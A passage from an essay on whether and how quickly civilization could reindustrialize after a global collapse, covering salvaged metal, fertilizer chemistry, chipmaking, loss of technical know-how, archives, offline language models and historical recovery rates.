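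Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, also for the Geological Survey, puts all copper production up to 2015 at 600 million tons. Adding a decade at a little over 20 million tons a year brings the total to around 800 million, not far short of the 980 million tons in remaining reserves. Some of the copper already produced is in landfills. Graedel cites estimates of 225 million tonnes of copper in landfills worldwide and 850 million tonnes of iron in American ones. Almost nobody has mined landfills for metal, because it is scattered through other waste, so survivors would have little reason to start there.

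### Finding, cutting, sorting and melting

Finding metal would take little skill at first. The textbook chapter *Wealth from the Earth* estimates that the United States had 525 pounds of copper in use per person in 2000, including 209 pounds in infrastructure and 168 in buildings. For a household of two or three people, the share in buildings would be around 190 kilograms. If their house weighs 100 tonnes and contains that share, it is about 0.2 percent copper, a lower concentration than in the ore from an average American mine. But the copper in the house is already metal, in wires and pipes that can be pulled out by hand. If a worker strips 20 kilograms a day, collecting a tonne takes fifty days and requires no crushing or smelting.

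Cutting steel would be slower without the hydraulic shears and oxygen-fed gas torches that scrapyards use. Somebody with a hacksaw can get through a reinforcing bar in minutes but might spend days on a large beam. A smith can also heat part of a beam until it glows and cut it with a chisel, and cast iron shatters under a sledgehammer. Much of the world's steel is inside concrete, which people would have to break up first. Survivors would presumably start with rails, axles, railings and pipes and leave skyscrapers for later.

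Next they would have to sort the scrap. A magnet picks out most steel, copper and brass show their colors when scratched, aluminium is light, and a grinding wheel throws different sparks from hard and soft steels. Sorting matters because people often cannot separate metals once they have been melted together. Graedel notes that refiners can recover copper and lead at high purity, but that stainless steel is recycled as stainless steel, without separating out its nickel. A few tenths of a percent of copper can make steel crack when a smith works it hot, and ordinary furnaces don't remove it, so someone has to strip the motors and wiring from a car before melting the rest. The simplest rule is to make springs from springs and rails from rails. Copper is easier to reuse, since about two thirds of it goes into products in pure form.

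The last step needs heat, but far less than smelting does. Lead melts at 327 °C, zinc at 420, aluminium at 660, brass at roughly 930 and copper at 1,085. A charcoal fire with bellows can melt all of these, and cast iron too, at about 1,200. Steel melts at around 1,450 to 1,500 °C, which is hard to reach in a small workshop. Smiths can instead hammer it into shape at about 1,000 °C, or feed it into a tall charcoal furnace, where it absorbs carbon and comes out as molten cast iron.

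Melting a kilogram of copper takes about 0.7 megajoules in theory, a hundredth of what it takes to produce a kilogram from ore. Even a furnace that wasted nine tenths of its heat would use only about a tenth of the energy needed to start from ore. Scrap aluminium is even more useful, because making aluminium from ore in quantity takes a great deal of electricity, while survivors with no power station could still cast it from engine parts. Rodriguez describes a machinist who in the 1980s built a metalworking shop out of clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. He had a modern scrapyard and a modern education, but the project suggests that a few people could build a lathe from scrap and then use it to make parts for better machines.

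### How long the metal would last

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dartnell said that even after 1,000 years, people could smelt the remains of a skyscraper with the methods of the 1600s, because badly corroded metal is effectively a very rich ore. He is right about the chemistry, since rust can be more than 60 percent iron, about twice the grade of the average iron resource. But rust also crumbles and washes away, so although a fallen tower would leave a mound worth mining, iron spread as thinly as in a thousand kilometers of fence would leave only a faint stain in the soil.

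How much steel survives as metal depends mostly on its thickness and how damp its surroundings are. Bare steel outdoors in a temperate climate loses very roughly 20 micrometers a year from each exposed face, more near the sea and far less in a desert. At that rate, each face would lose 2 millimeters in 100 years, enough to destroy car bodies, roofing sheets and cans. After 500 years the loss would be 10 millimeters, and most reinforcing bars would be gone wherever the concrete had cracked. After 2,000 years it would be 40 millimeters, and little would remain except large castings and whatever lay somewhere dry or airless. For example, Roman soldiers buried about 875,000 iron nails at Inchtuthil in Scotland in the first century, and when excavators dug them up in 1960, the outer nails had rusted into a crust that protected the ones inside.

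To estimate how many people the steel could support, we can use the minimum that Watari and Fishman (2025) cite in *Steel flows and stocks in the Global South highlight development gaps*, which is 2 to 3 tonnes in use per person for decent housing, transport and sanitation. The next table starts from 14 billion tonnes and assumes that people collect a tenth of what survives. The surviving shares are guesses based on the corrosion rates above and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, or by more in the last row. The final column uses 100 kilograms per person a year, about what Britain produced in 1850.

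| Years after collapse | Share still metal | Collected (million tonnes) | People supplied at 2.5 tonnes each | Years of supply for 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 980 | 390 million | 980 |
| 500 | 20% | 280 | 110 million | 280 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 28 | 11 million | 28 |

The years of supply don't account for recycling, which would stretch them, or further rusting, which would shorten them. Still, a society of a few million people could run on scrap steel for generations if it began within 500 years. A society of a billion would have to mine, but by the time a population had grown that large, it would probably have the machines to do so. This is the weak point in Hoyle's argument as it applies to metal, because salvage could carry people through the stage at which poor ore is hardest to use.

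Copper would outlast steel, since it corrodes at around a micrometer a year or less, and Bronze Age objects are common in museums. Perhaps half of it would still be metal after 2,000 years. Aluminium is harder to judge because it has been cheap enough for wide use for little more than a century. The aluminium statue in London's Piccadilly Circus has stood outdoors since 1893, but the metal can pit and corrodes in contact with damp concrete. Losing aluminium would also matter more, because people can smelt corroded copper or iron with charcoal but would need large-scale electrolysis to recover corroded aluminium.

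### Sulfur, phosphorus and nitrogen

Survivors could salvage metal from old objects, but they could recover little fertilizer or acid. Sulfur is mainly used to make sulfuric acid, which goes into fertilizers, batteries, explosives and metal refining. Saloum (2026), in *Sulfur*, reports that about 90 percent of the sulfur used in the US is in the form of sulfuric acid, and that US producers recover nearly all their elemental sulfur from oil refineries and gas plants. A society without an oil industry would lose that source. Rodriguez adds that miners have already taken most of the easily reached volcanic sulfur.

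The best substitute is pyrite, or fool's gold, a common compound of iron and sulfur. Roasting it gives off sulfur dioxide. Eighteenth-century manufacturers turned that gas into sulfuric acid by mixing it with steam and nitrogen oxides in large boxes lined with lead. Survivors could salvage the lead from roofs and car batteries. Smelting copper sulfide ore yields the same gas. Gypsum is another option, and Saloum calls the sulfur in it "almost limitless", but extracting it requires a kiln at well over 1,000 °C. For the first few decades, survivors could also use the millions of tonnes of unsold sulfur piled up at some refineries and gas plants, notably in Alberta.

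Phosphorus has no substitute in farming. USGS (2026) estimates that the world has more than 300 billion tons of phosphate rock, over a thousand years' worth at the present rate of mining. The largest deposits are in northern Africa, the Middle East, China and the United States, so the difficulty would be transporting it elsewhere. Farmers without access to it could return manure and human waste to the fields and spread crushed bones, which work better after treatment with sulfuric acid. These methods take a lot of labor and would not support modern yields.

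Nitrogen makes up most of the air, in a form that crops cannot use. Beans and clover host bacteria that convert it, but a field planted with clover can't grow wheat at the same time. Industry converts it by forcing nitrogen and hydrogen together over a catalyst at several hundred degrees and around 200 times atmospheric pressure. That takes strong steel vessels and good compressors, and the first commercial plant opened only in 1913. By 1905, Norwegian engineers were already using a cruder method, blowing air through an electric arc. It needed about 65,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne of nitrogen, so the windmill that Rodriguez mentions, which produces 50,000 a year, could fertilize seven or eight hectares. A country with large dams would have enough electricity to make explosives and fertilize some of its fields this way. Most farmers would have to rely on clover and manure until chemists rebuilt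 the high-pressure process.

### From electricity to AI chips

A society that had solved all these problems would have roughly the technology of 1900 to 1930, with steel, railways, electric light and fertilizer. It would have reindustrialized but would still be far from able to train an advanced AI system. The first time, about 140 years passed between the first public power stations and GPT-4.

Most of that gap is in making computer chips. The raw material is quartz, one of the most common minerals on Earth. Heating it with carbon in an arc furnace produces silicon that is about 99 percent pure, and a society with 1910 technology could do this. Chipmakers need silicon with less than about one foreign atom in a billion. To purify it that far, chemists convert the silicon into a liquid compound, distill the liquid repeatedly, and turn it back into solid silicon. Then they melt the silicon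 and slowly pull out a single crystal, which they saw into thin discs and polish almost perfectly flat.

The next step is lithography, or printing with light. Workers coat a disc with a chemical that reacts to light, project a pattern onto it, and etch away the parts the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this with dozens of patterns, adding layers of metal and insulation in between. Each pattern must line up with the last to within a few billionths of a meter. The first commercial microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors (tiny electrical switches), while a leading AI chip has more than 100 billion. To print the finest layers, chip factories use extreme ultraviolet light, which a machine produces by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines. It buys the mirrors and lasers from Germany and other parts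 from thousands of suppliers. Japanese firms make much of the light-sensitive coating, and most of the factories that use the machines are in Taiwan and South Korea. A new factory of this kind costs $20 billion or more.

Raw materials would probably not be the main obstacle to making chips, because each chip contains so little of any material. But chipmaking uses dozens of elements, and producers obtain several of them only as by-products of refining more common metals. Philibert and Arndt note that copper mines supply most of the world's selenium and tellurium, and that only one mine in the world is primarily a cobalt mine. Gallium comes from aluminium refining, and much germanium from zinc refining. People who got all their copper and aluminium from ruins would not get these metals' by-products, and would have to reopen mines or recover traces from old electronics.

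Scale would be a more serious obstacle. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, using secondhand equipment and wafers he had bought. A small industrial society might therefore be able to make chips like those of the early 1970s fairly quickly. More advanced chips require factories that can recover their costs only by selling to hundreds of millions of people, and specialists in so many fields that a country of ten million would struggle to train them all.

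The descendants would not need the latest chips to train a powerful AI, however. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A good graphics chip from 2012 could do about 4 trillion a second. A million of them running at a third of that speed would finish in about six months and draw around 235 megawatts, the output of a fairly large dam. Linking a million such chips would be extremely difficult, and newer AI systems have used much more computation. But factories made those chips without extreme ultraviolet light, and people who already knew the best training methods could get more out of each one. The descendants may therefore be able to do without extreme ultraviolet machines, which are the hardest machines in the whole chain to build.

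This gap determines how long a recovering society would have electricity, antibiotics and railways before it faced the danger again. Its people could use that time to build stable institutions or to grow rich enough to be cautious. They might have more than a century if they had to repeat every invention, but only a few decades if they had good books and a large population.

### Salvaged chips

Old hardware could greatly shorten the gap, but probably only for a few decades after the collapse. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips in roughly three months. Data centers now hold millions of chips at least that good. If 1 percent of them still worked, survivors could in principle repeat the training run with about 20 megawatts of electricity, which a modest hydroelectric station could supply. Running an already trained model would take far less, perhaps a single cabinet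 of equipment, so there might be no gap at all after a shallow collapse.

The chips would deteriorate in storage. Silicon is very stable, but moisture corrodes the contacts around it, solder joints crack, capacitors dry out, and the memory that holds a machine's start-up instructions slowly loses its charge. Most boards in a damp, unheated building would probably fail within a few decades. Spares sealed in bags and kept dry could last much longer, though nobody knows how long, since the first integrated circuits are less than seventy years old.

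A broken chip would teach engineers much less than a broken steam engine. Someone who takes apart an engine can see how to build another, but the features on a modern chip are too small to see with an ordinary microscope, and an electron microscope would show the layout but not how to make it. The machines that printed the chip would help little more, because they need constant maintenance and chemicals that spoil within a year or so. Salvaged chips would speed up rebuilding most if some still worked when engineers began to build their own factories, since even an old laptop can control a furnace or check a circuit design.

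## How technical knowledge is lost and recovered

Fuel and scrap metal are useful only to people who know how to use them. Practitioners hold most of that know-how, and much of it is *tacit knowledge*, skill that is hard to learn from written instructions alone. Some is also recorded in books, some can be recovered by taking machines apart, and a growing share exists only on drives and servers. Practitioners are the best source, but they have limited time to pass on what they know. A machinist who is forty when society collapses has perhaps thirty years to train a successor, and will spend much of that time growing food.

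In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez argued that the most valuable knowledge tends to be the most widely held. Brain surgeons are rare, but survivors would need them much less than general practitioners, and it is hard to imagine everyone forgetting that germs cause disease. She looked for critical jobs rare enough to disappear and found almost none. Even if 99 percent of people died, plenty of chemists with doctorates would remain. She expected some critical jobs to disappear only if 99.99 percent died. A profession with 100,000 members worldwide would have 1,000 left at 99 percent and ten at 99.99 percent, with those ten probably on different continents.

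This is convincing for medicine and farming, but less so for industry. As Rodriguez says, no single person knows how to run a power grid. *Human major transitions from the perspective of distributed adaptations* argues that know-how spread across many people lasts only in populations that are large, dense or well connected. Even if every necessary specialist survived a collapse, they could be too scattered to restart the grid.

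### Canoes, concrete and a bomb material

In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described how people on the Torres Islands, in the north of what is now Vanuatu, had stopped making seagoing canoes. Only a few specialists had made them, and when those men died nobody could take over. The other islanders knew what a canoe was and why they wanted one, but they had to use bamboo rafts instead. Rodriguez finds the case troubling because the islanders went without canoes for generations and could not leave.

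Roman concrete troubles her more, since the Pantheon and the Colosseum stood in plain view the whole time. She writes that people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, when Portland cement was patented. The gap was less clear-cut than that, since some Mediterranean builders kept adding volcanic ash to lime mortar, and in the 1750s the English engineer John Smeaton worked out how to make a lime that sets under water.

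Builders also had a book by the Roman architect Vitruvius, which described the ingredients of concrete and which scholars had copies of throughout the Middle Ages. He told builders to soak the lime in water before mixing it. In 2023 researchers found signs that Romans often mixed dry quicklime straight into the ash, which heats the mixture and leaves lumps of lime that later dissolve and reseal cracks. An unfinished building site at Pompeii, described in 2025, had heaps of quicklime and ash that workers had already mixed dry. Someone who followed Vitruvius exactly would have made decent concrete but would not have learned to mix the quicklime dry.

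Fogbank, a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads, is a more recent case, and the society that lost the ability to make it was rich and at peace. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When engineers began refurbishing the warheads about a decade later, they found that the plant had kept few records and that nearly all the experienced staff had left. They built a new plant, but the Fogbank it made was faulty. One of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed, and modern purification removed it. The first makers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they believed they were doing would have left it out. The trouble cost nearly $70 million and caused a delay of at least a year.

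### Henrich's model of skill and population

In the Torres Islands and in Tennessee, a craft was lost with the small group of specialists who knew it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that a shrinking population can lose skills even when every generation keeps teaching them. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) models N people learning a skill, such as making nets, each with a skill score z. Everyone tries to copy the best performer. Most fall short, most commonly by an amount α. But learners' scores vary by an amount β, and a few do better than the person they copied, through luck or a good idea.

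Henrich assumes a particular bell-like curve for the results, with a long upper tail, and the rest follows in a few steps. The tail pulls the average learner up slightly, so that the average shortfall is α − εβ, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The best of N learners can be expected to beat the group's average by β ln N. The next generation copies that person and again falls short by α − εβ. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

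Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill improves when this is positive and decays when it is negative. The dividing line is a critical number of learners:

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

A skill that is hard to copy has a high α, and a modest increase in difficulty greatly raises the number of learners needed to preserve it. That number is about 620 if α is seven times β, 1,670 at eight times, and 4,550 at nine times. N counts only people who are learning the skill and can observe one another, so it is far smaller than the whole population. Henrich (2006) explained that "skill" in the model includes knowledge.

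Henrich's main case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Part of the difference arose because Tasmanians stopped making some tools. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from soon afterward. Tasmanians probably also gave up warm sewn clothing, and fish bones disappear from their refuse. Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours that one group had even lost the ability to make fire, but Henrich does not list fire among the losses. Stone tools got slightly better over the same period, which is consistent with the model because a simple skill can stay above its threshold while a difficult one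 falls below it.

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 4,000 people at European contact. Excluding children, older people and one sex leaves roughly 800 learners for a typical craft. He tests the suggestion that Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools by comparing them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who hunted similar animals in a similar climate. The Fuegians had nets, bows, sewn bark canoes and arrows that took 14 steps and seven tools to make. Their population was at least twice as large, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north.

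In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and its use to explain the past. They mainly object to the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. In small societies, children seem to learn mostly from their parents. Simulations show no link between population size and skill if people learn only from their parents or copy what most others do. They also argue that learners can practice more when good teachers are scarce, and that a village whose catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90 may keep using its nets.

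Henrich had partly anticipated the point about parents. If only a fraction p of learning comes from the best performer and the rest from parents, his equation becomes Δz̄ = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]. Change is slower, but the threshold stays the same unless p is zero. The equation also implies that children match their parents on average, which is optimistic. The disagreement is therefore about whether enough people seek out the best teacher. Survivors trying to repair a pump probably would, if they could reach that teacher.

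There are two further reasons for doubt. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case Tasmanians perhaps never fished. Henrich replies that never developing fishing would be just as puzzling. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population matters much less when complexity is defined as how much a tool's parts depend on one another rather than how hard the tool is to copy.

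Tests on real societies have given mixed results. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review in which more than two thirds of the tests failed to support the population hypothesis. Among foragers, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population size does. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had more tools and more complex ones. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* treats the question as open. Most survivors would be farmers, so the positive result from farming and herding groups is probably the more relevant one.

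Even if Henrich is right, the decay he describes is slow. Tasmanians took thousands of years to lose bone tools. A population that grew by 1 percent a year would be ten times larger after 230 years, and might climb back above the threshold before it had lost much. Written instructions would also help by reducing α. In the formula, lowering α by 2.3β cuts the number of learners required by a factor of ten.

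Specialization looks like the more urgent danger. In *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023) simulated populations that invent and forget tools. A population of 800 settled at around 2,500 tools whether it was undivided or split into ten guilds with separate knowledge. When the population varied between 600 and 1,000, the undivided one ranged from 2,140 to 2,850 tools, while the one with guilds ranged from 1,520 to 3,580. A guild of only ten people sometimes lost everything it knew. Industrial society has thousands of specialized groups, many of them small, and a collapse would be a far larger shock than any in the simulation.

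### What libraries could teach

The Torres Islanders and the Tasmanians had no books. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries in the world, including some 700,000 in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear allies. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries. She concludes that at least some survivors could relearn hygiene, crop rotation, and basic physics and chemistry, and that what they learned would spread.

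The figure of 80,000 is imprecise because it counts libraries in any country that contains a desert, and most of those libraries are presumably in the wetter parts where people live. Most of the world's libraries also belong to schools, which own few books on subjects like smelting. But survivors could find nearly all the textbook knowledge of 1950 in a few hundred university libraries, if the roofs were sound and people nearby could still read the language.

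The Japanese domain of Saga came close to testing what people can do with a technical book and no practitioner when it set out to make iron cannon around 1850. Its engineers had a Dutch manual on the foundry at Liège but no foreign founder to consult, so they built a furnace from the book. The early castings failed, but within a few years the domain was making usable guns, and another Japanese engineer used the same manual to build a Western blast furnace. Saga also had potters who could make heat-resistant brick and metalworkers who had handled molten metal all their lives, so it was skilled people who used the book to work out what to attempt next.

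More recent technology has been harder to learn this way. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. The design had been published and the scientists were experts, but he found no team that had succeeded using only written sources. Those who got a laser working had spent time with someone who already had one.

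Home metalworking is among the easier skills to recover. Rodriguez notes that the machinist who built a workshop from scrap inspired a seven-book series, and that many readers have since done the same. The designer Thomas Thwaites had less success building a toaster. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, recounts that he smelted the ore himself and tried to make plastic from oil, and that the finished toaster worked for thirty seconds. He could look up any information he wanted, but he lacked the network of trades that normally supplies a toaster factory.

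Surviving objects can replace some of those trades. Rodriguez's best example is the lead screw, the long, accurately threaded rod that guides the cutting tool on a lathe. Craftsmen took two or three centuries to produce the first precise ones. Anyone who salvages a good one can use it to cut more, without knowing how the first was made.

Just knowing that something is possible also saves time. Around 1821, Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, completed a writing system for his own language. Seeing that marks on paper could represent speech was enough to start him on the work. Dartnell's favorite example, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, is germ theory. The Romans had glass and could have made a microscope if someone had told them there was something to look for. Dartnell made crude glass in a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash. Survivors who remembered only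 that invisible living things cause disease would skip many centuries of error. Such knowledge helps less when the main obstacle is making the thing. Knowing that computers had existed would bring a recovering society little closer to producing pure silicon.

### Drives, disks and the cost of copying

Most software, many engineering drawings, and nearly all AI research, including safety research, have never been on paper. *history and digital preservation* (2024) compares two views on how secure such material is. The historian Ian Milligan holds that archivists had largely averted a "digital dark age" by 2001. Ageh and colleagues expect that knowledge "will almost certainly be lost" without new arrangements. A collapse would cause the loss they expect, because the archives Milligan describes depend on staff and electricity.

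The table gives round figures for media that nobody maintains. The longest lifetimes are projections, since nobody has had these materials for that long.

| Medium | Rough life without upkeep | Needed to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Years to a decade or two | Compatible computer |
| Hard disk | A few decades | Compatible computer, and a disk that still spins |
| Magnetic tape | A few decades | Matching tape drive and computer |
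| Cheap acidic paper | 50–100 years | Eyes |
| Acid-free paper, kept dry | Several centuries | Eyes |
| Microfilm, cool and dry | Up to about 500 years | Strong lens and a light |
| Film printed with digital code | 500–1,000 years | Scanner and computer |
| Etched metal | Thousands of years | Eyes or a microscope |
| Laser-written glass | 10,000 years | Special microscope and computer |

Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away. A hard disk's magnetic pattern lasts longer, but its bearings and heads seize, and a technician may need a dust-free room to get it spinning again. Even a perfect disk is useless without a computer that can connect to it, an operating system, and the programs that open its files. Some programs can't start without contacting a company's server.

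Digital documents can outlast the devices that store them, because a few gigabytes can be copied from device to device indefinitely. If 10,000 people each kept a copy, and each copy independently had a one in a thousand chance of lasting fifty years, the chance that at least one survived would be over 99.99 percent. But the copies aren't independent, because they all need a working computer. If the last old computer fails before anyone makes a new one, copying stops everywhere at once. Copying is therefore a good way to preserve knowledge through a shallow collapse, or if one region keeps its industry, but a poor one if society returns to pre-industrial farming.

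Descendants would also have strong reasons to read old disks. An investor could get rich by learning which technologies had been profitable the first time, and historians would want the other records. With good enough instruments, engineers might read the magnetic pattern directly from a hard disk that no longer spins, but they couldn't recover data from flash memory that had lost its charge. People with such instruments would already have advanced electronics. Old hard disks might therefore speed up the last stage of recovery, including the return to AI, but they wouldn't help people relearn ironworking a century earlier.

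### Archives built for the purpose

In 1945 James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked his chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, to consider microfilming the record of civilization and burying about ten copies around the country. Metcalf drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped it, partly because news of the project might cause panic and partly because libraries in university towns would probably survive anyway. Rodriguez retells this story from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Microfilm is still one of the better choices for preserving knowledge because it is compact and a reader needs only a lens and daylight.

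Dartnell's *The Knowledge* takes the opposite approach and fits the essentials into one ordinary book. It has room only for principles and a few recipes, but it has sold in many countries, so no single fire could destroy every copy. Dartnell also wants a much larger "total book" that leads readers from simple techniques to harder ones, which he thinks Wikipedia fails to do. He suggests storing copies around the world, with conspicuous markers to guide survivors to them, but nobody has carried out this plan.

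The Long Now Foundation's Manual for Civilization is a collection of a few thousand books for sustaining or rebuilding society. It includes practical works, history, literature and science fiction. The books are kept in a bar on the San Francisco waterfront, where they help start conversations about the idea but are vulnerable to earthquakes. Alexander Rose, the foundation's director, sees a limit to any such collection. He told the foundation that aqueducts were worthless after the fall of Rome "without a society around them" to maintain them.

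In 2020, GitHub, a website where programmers share code, stored a snapshot of its public projects on 186 reels of film in a disused coal mine in the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. The Long Now Foundation's *Digital dark age* lists the foundation as a partner in the archive program. Most of the film holds data as patterns of tiny dots, with an introduction in ordinary text. The cold and remoteness protect the film, but they would also keep it from almost everyone who might want it. Anyone who did reach it would need a scanner and a computer to use the code. Data stored with Microsoft's Project Silica, which its researchers presented in February 2026, would be even harder to read. A laser writes several terabytes into a piece of glass the size of a coaster, and reading them requires a specialized microscope and software.

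Etched metal avoids most of this but holds less. The Long Now's Rosetta Disk, a palm-sized nickel disk, carries some 13,000 pages, or about forty books, in tiny print that can be read through an optical microscope. A survivor would still have to know to look at the disk under a microscope.

Longreads' *century scale storage* (2024) emphasizes the people who look after a storage medium more than the medium itself. It describes a sense of duty among badly paid museum staff that was harder to find among technology workers who build storage products. Medieval monks preserved Vitruvius's writing for centuries by copying it onto new parchment, though probably few of them cared about concrete. A town is more likely to maintain a collection it consults every week than one in a sealed vault.

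### A language model on a laptop

Survivors could put their questions to a language model, something no earlier society could have left behind. A compressed model with eight billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about five gigabytes and runs offline on an ordinary laptop, which one solar panel can power. Survivors whose mortar did not set could describe the problem and get a list of likely causes in their own language, without knowing which book to open. Models that accept images could analyze a photograph of a cracked casting.

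Small models also generate false information, and they are least reliable on rare subjects, where survivors would most need help. Few people today have written about running a lead-chamber acid plant, for example. A wrong ratio in a recipe for acid or medicine could kill someone before anyone noticed the mistake. A sensible kit would therefore include scanned manuals and a copy of the English Wikipedia, which takes up a little over 100 gigabytes with pictures, and users would check the model's answers against them. A model also can't supply what nobody wrote down. The Fogbank engineers could have learned a good deal about chemistry from one, but not about an impurity that the original makers had never noticed.

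The laptop might last ten or twenty years, and a few sealed spares could extend that. Some survivors of an AI catastrophe would refuse to switch it on. For those who did, its best use might be to write things down while it still worked. They could have it draft a manual for the ores, crops and machines in their district, get the surviving smiths and nurses to correct it, and print the result. Laser toner on acid-free paper should last about as long as the paper, whereas many inkjet inks run when wet.

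## How likely recovery is and how long it could take

Survivors would probably have the fuel, scrap metal and many of the books they needed to rebuild industry, but their descendants might not do it, or might take a long time. No industrial civilization has collapsed worldwide, so researchers have to estimate the odds from older and smaller collapses, the pace at which complex societies first grew, and the only industrial revolution that has happened.

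### Population declines in prehistory

Archaeologists can date charcoal, bone and seeds by measuring the radioactive carbon left in them. If a region yields many dated remains from one century and few from the next, its population probably fell. Riris, Silva and colleagues applied this idea to 16 regions on six continents over 30,000 years in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024). They fitted a curve of steady exponential growth to each region and found 154 downturns, which were periods when the number of dated remains fell clearly below the curve.

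The median downturn lasted 98 years, and about a fifth lasted more than 500. It is tempting to read these as recovery times, but they aren't. A downturn ended when activity came back within the range the curve allowed, and in 86 percent of cases activity was still lower than when the downturn began. The researchers scored each recovery with a formula that simplifies to

resilience = (F − G) / (F + G)

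where F is the size of the fall and G is the gap that remained at the end. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The median was 0.64, which works out to a remaining gap of about 22 percent of the fall. If activity had dropped from 100 to 60, it would have climbed back to about 91. New downturns often struck before populations could make up the rest.

The main finding of Riris and colleagues is that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered more fully. If so, industrial society is poorly prepared, because it has been through few downturns. But the way they measure frequency makes the finding harder to trust. They divide a downturn's place in its region's sequence (2 for the second, 8 for the eighth) by its length. A short downturn therefore scores as frequent even if it followed centuries of calm. Short downturns also have less time to become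 deep, so some of the correlation may come from how frequency is calculated.

Radiocarbon dates also track how many people were active in a place, not what they knew how to do. A valley counts as recovering whether the farmers' grandchildren plow it again or strangers move in after the farmers have all died. The people in these regions lived by skills that a village could maintain by itself, and many had neighbors who were doing better. The study is decent evidence that farming populations would grow back within a few centuries of most shocks, as long as the climate let them farm, but it has almost no bearing on whether they could make steel.

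### The growth of complex societies

Wand and Hoyer (2024), in *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution*, used the Seshat database to study how past societies were organized. Researchers have coded features of these societies century by century, including population, levels of government, writing and money. A statistical method combines nine of these features into a single score for social complexity, which accounts for 77 percent of the variation in the nine.

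Complex societies arose at very different dates, so Wand and Hoyer slid each region's record along the time axis until all of them crossed the same threshold at year zero. The scores then roughly followed one S-shaped curve:

f(x) = a / (1 + e^(−c(x − d))) + b

Here b is the low plateau where societies start, a + b is the high plateau they approach, c sets the steepness of the climb and d its midpoint. The climb took about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 with looser definitions of where the plateaus end. When the researchers timed the climb directly in 22 regions, without fitting the curve, the median was 2,100 years. They recommend treating the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

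The sample is biased toward success. Seshat had 35 regions, but the method requires a region to cross the threshold, so the analysis excluded the 12 that had not. Those regions might have crossed eventually, since they had only about six centuries of data on average, against nearly six thousand years for the others. Even so, the 2,500 years is how long the climb took in regions that completed it, and the data cannot give the odds of completing it.

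Nearly all the data also come from before 1850, so the high plateau represents the most complex societies that existed before industry. A collapse that left people with towns, writing, money and iron tools would put them near the top of this curve. The 2,500-year figure applies mainly to the deepest setback, in which people return to foraging or scattered villages. Even then, survivors might have books and ruins to learn from, which the original societies lacked, though many of those did learn from conquerors and neighbors.

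Wand and Hoyer also found that no region completed its rise in complexity under one continuous set of institutions. Periods of institutional continuity lasted about 500 years on average, and the longest lasted 1,700. Complexity often fell sharply and later recovered. Survivors' states would probably collapse several times during such a long rise, but this history suggests that the collapses would be more likely to delay recovery than prevent it.

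### Whether the industrial revolution was likely or lucky

The step from a complex farming society to an industrial one is much harder to judge, because industry began only in Britain. Rodriguez contrasts this with the origin of farming. People in several separate regions began farming within about 5,000 years of one another, soon after the last ice age ended, so farming seems likely to return wherever the climate suits it.

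Some economic historians think that other societies came close to industrializing. Between the first century BCE and the first century CE, the Roman Empire had a growing population, long-distance trade, rising demand for consumer goods, increasing coal production and property rights that encouraged investment. Northern Song China (960–1127) had blast furnaces, printing with movable type, water-powered textile machines and ships that carried hundreds of tons. Its officials registered 6.2 million households in 980 and 17.5 million in 1101, and sales of salt, which rich and poor people buy in about the same amount, grew by about 1 percent a year. The historian Eric Jones sees the beginnings of an industrial revolution there, but it had petered out by the time the dynasty fell in the thirteenth century.

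Some historians think a growing market was enough for a society to industrialize, and conclude that Rome and China were unlucky not to. Others hold that only an empire drawing resources from a wide area could have industrialized, which still leaves Rome as a candidate. A third group thinks Britain combined things no earlier society had: cheap coal, colonies, high wages, educated tinkerers and a culture that respected experiment. Some in this group trace the high wages to the Black Death, which killed so many workers that the survivors could demand higher pay. But the economic historian Gregory Clark found that these gains had vanished within a century. Another economic historian, Carl Frey, points out that the plague struck all of Europe, not just Britain, and emphasizes that the British government sided with factory owners against the workers whom machines displaced.

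That industry began only once doesn't settle the matter, because British machines and ideas spread so quickly that nobody else had time to industrialize independently. The date is weak evidence too. Suppose that after farming begins, each year brings the same small chance of an industrial revolution, with an average wait of M years. The probability density for a wait of t years is then

(1/M) × e^(−t/M)

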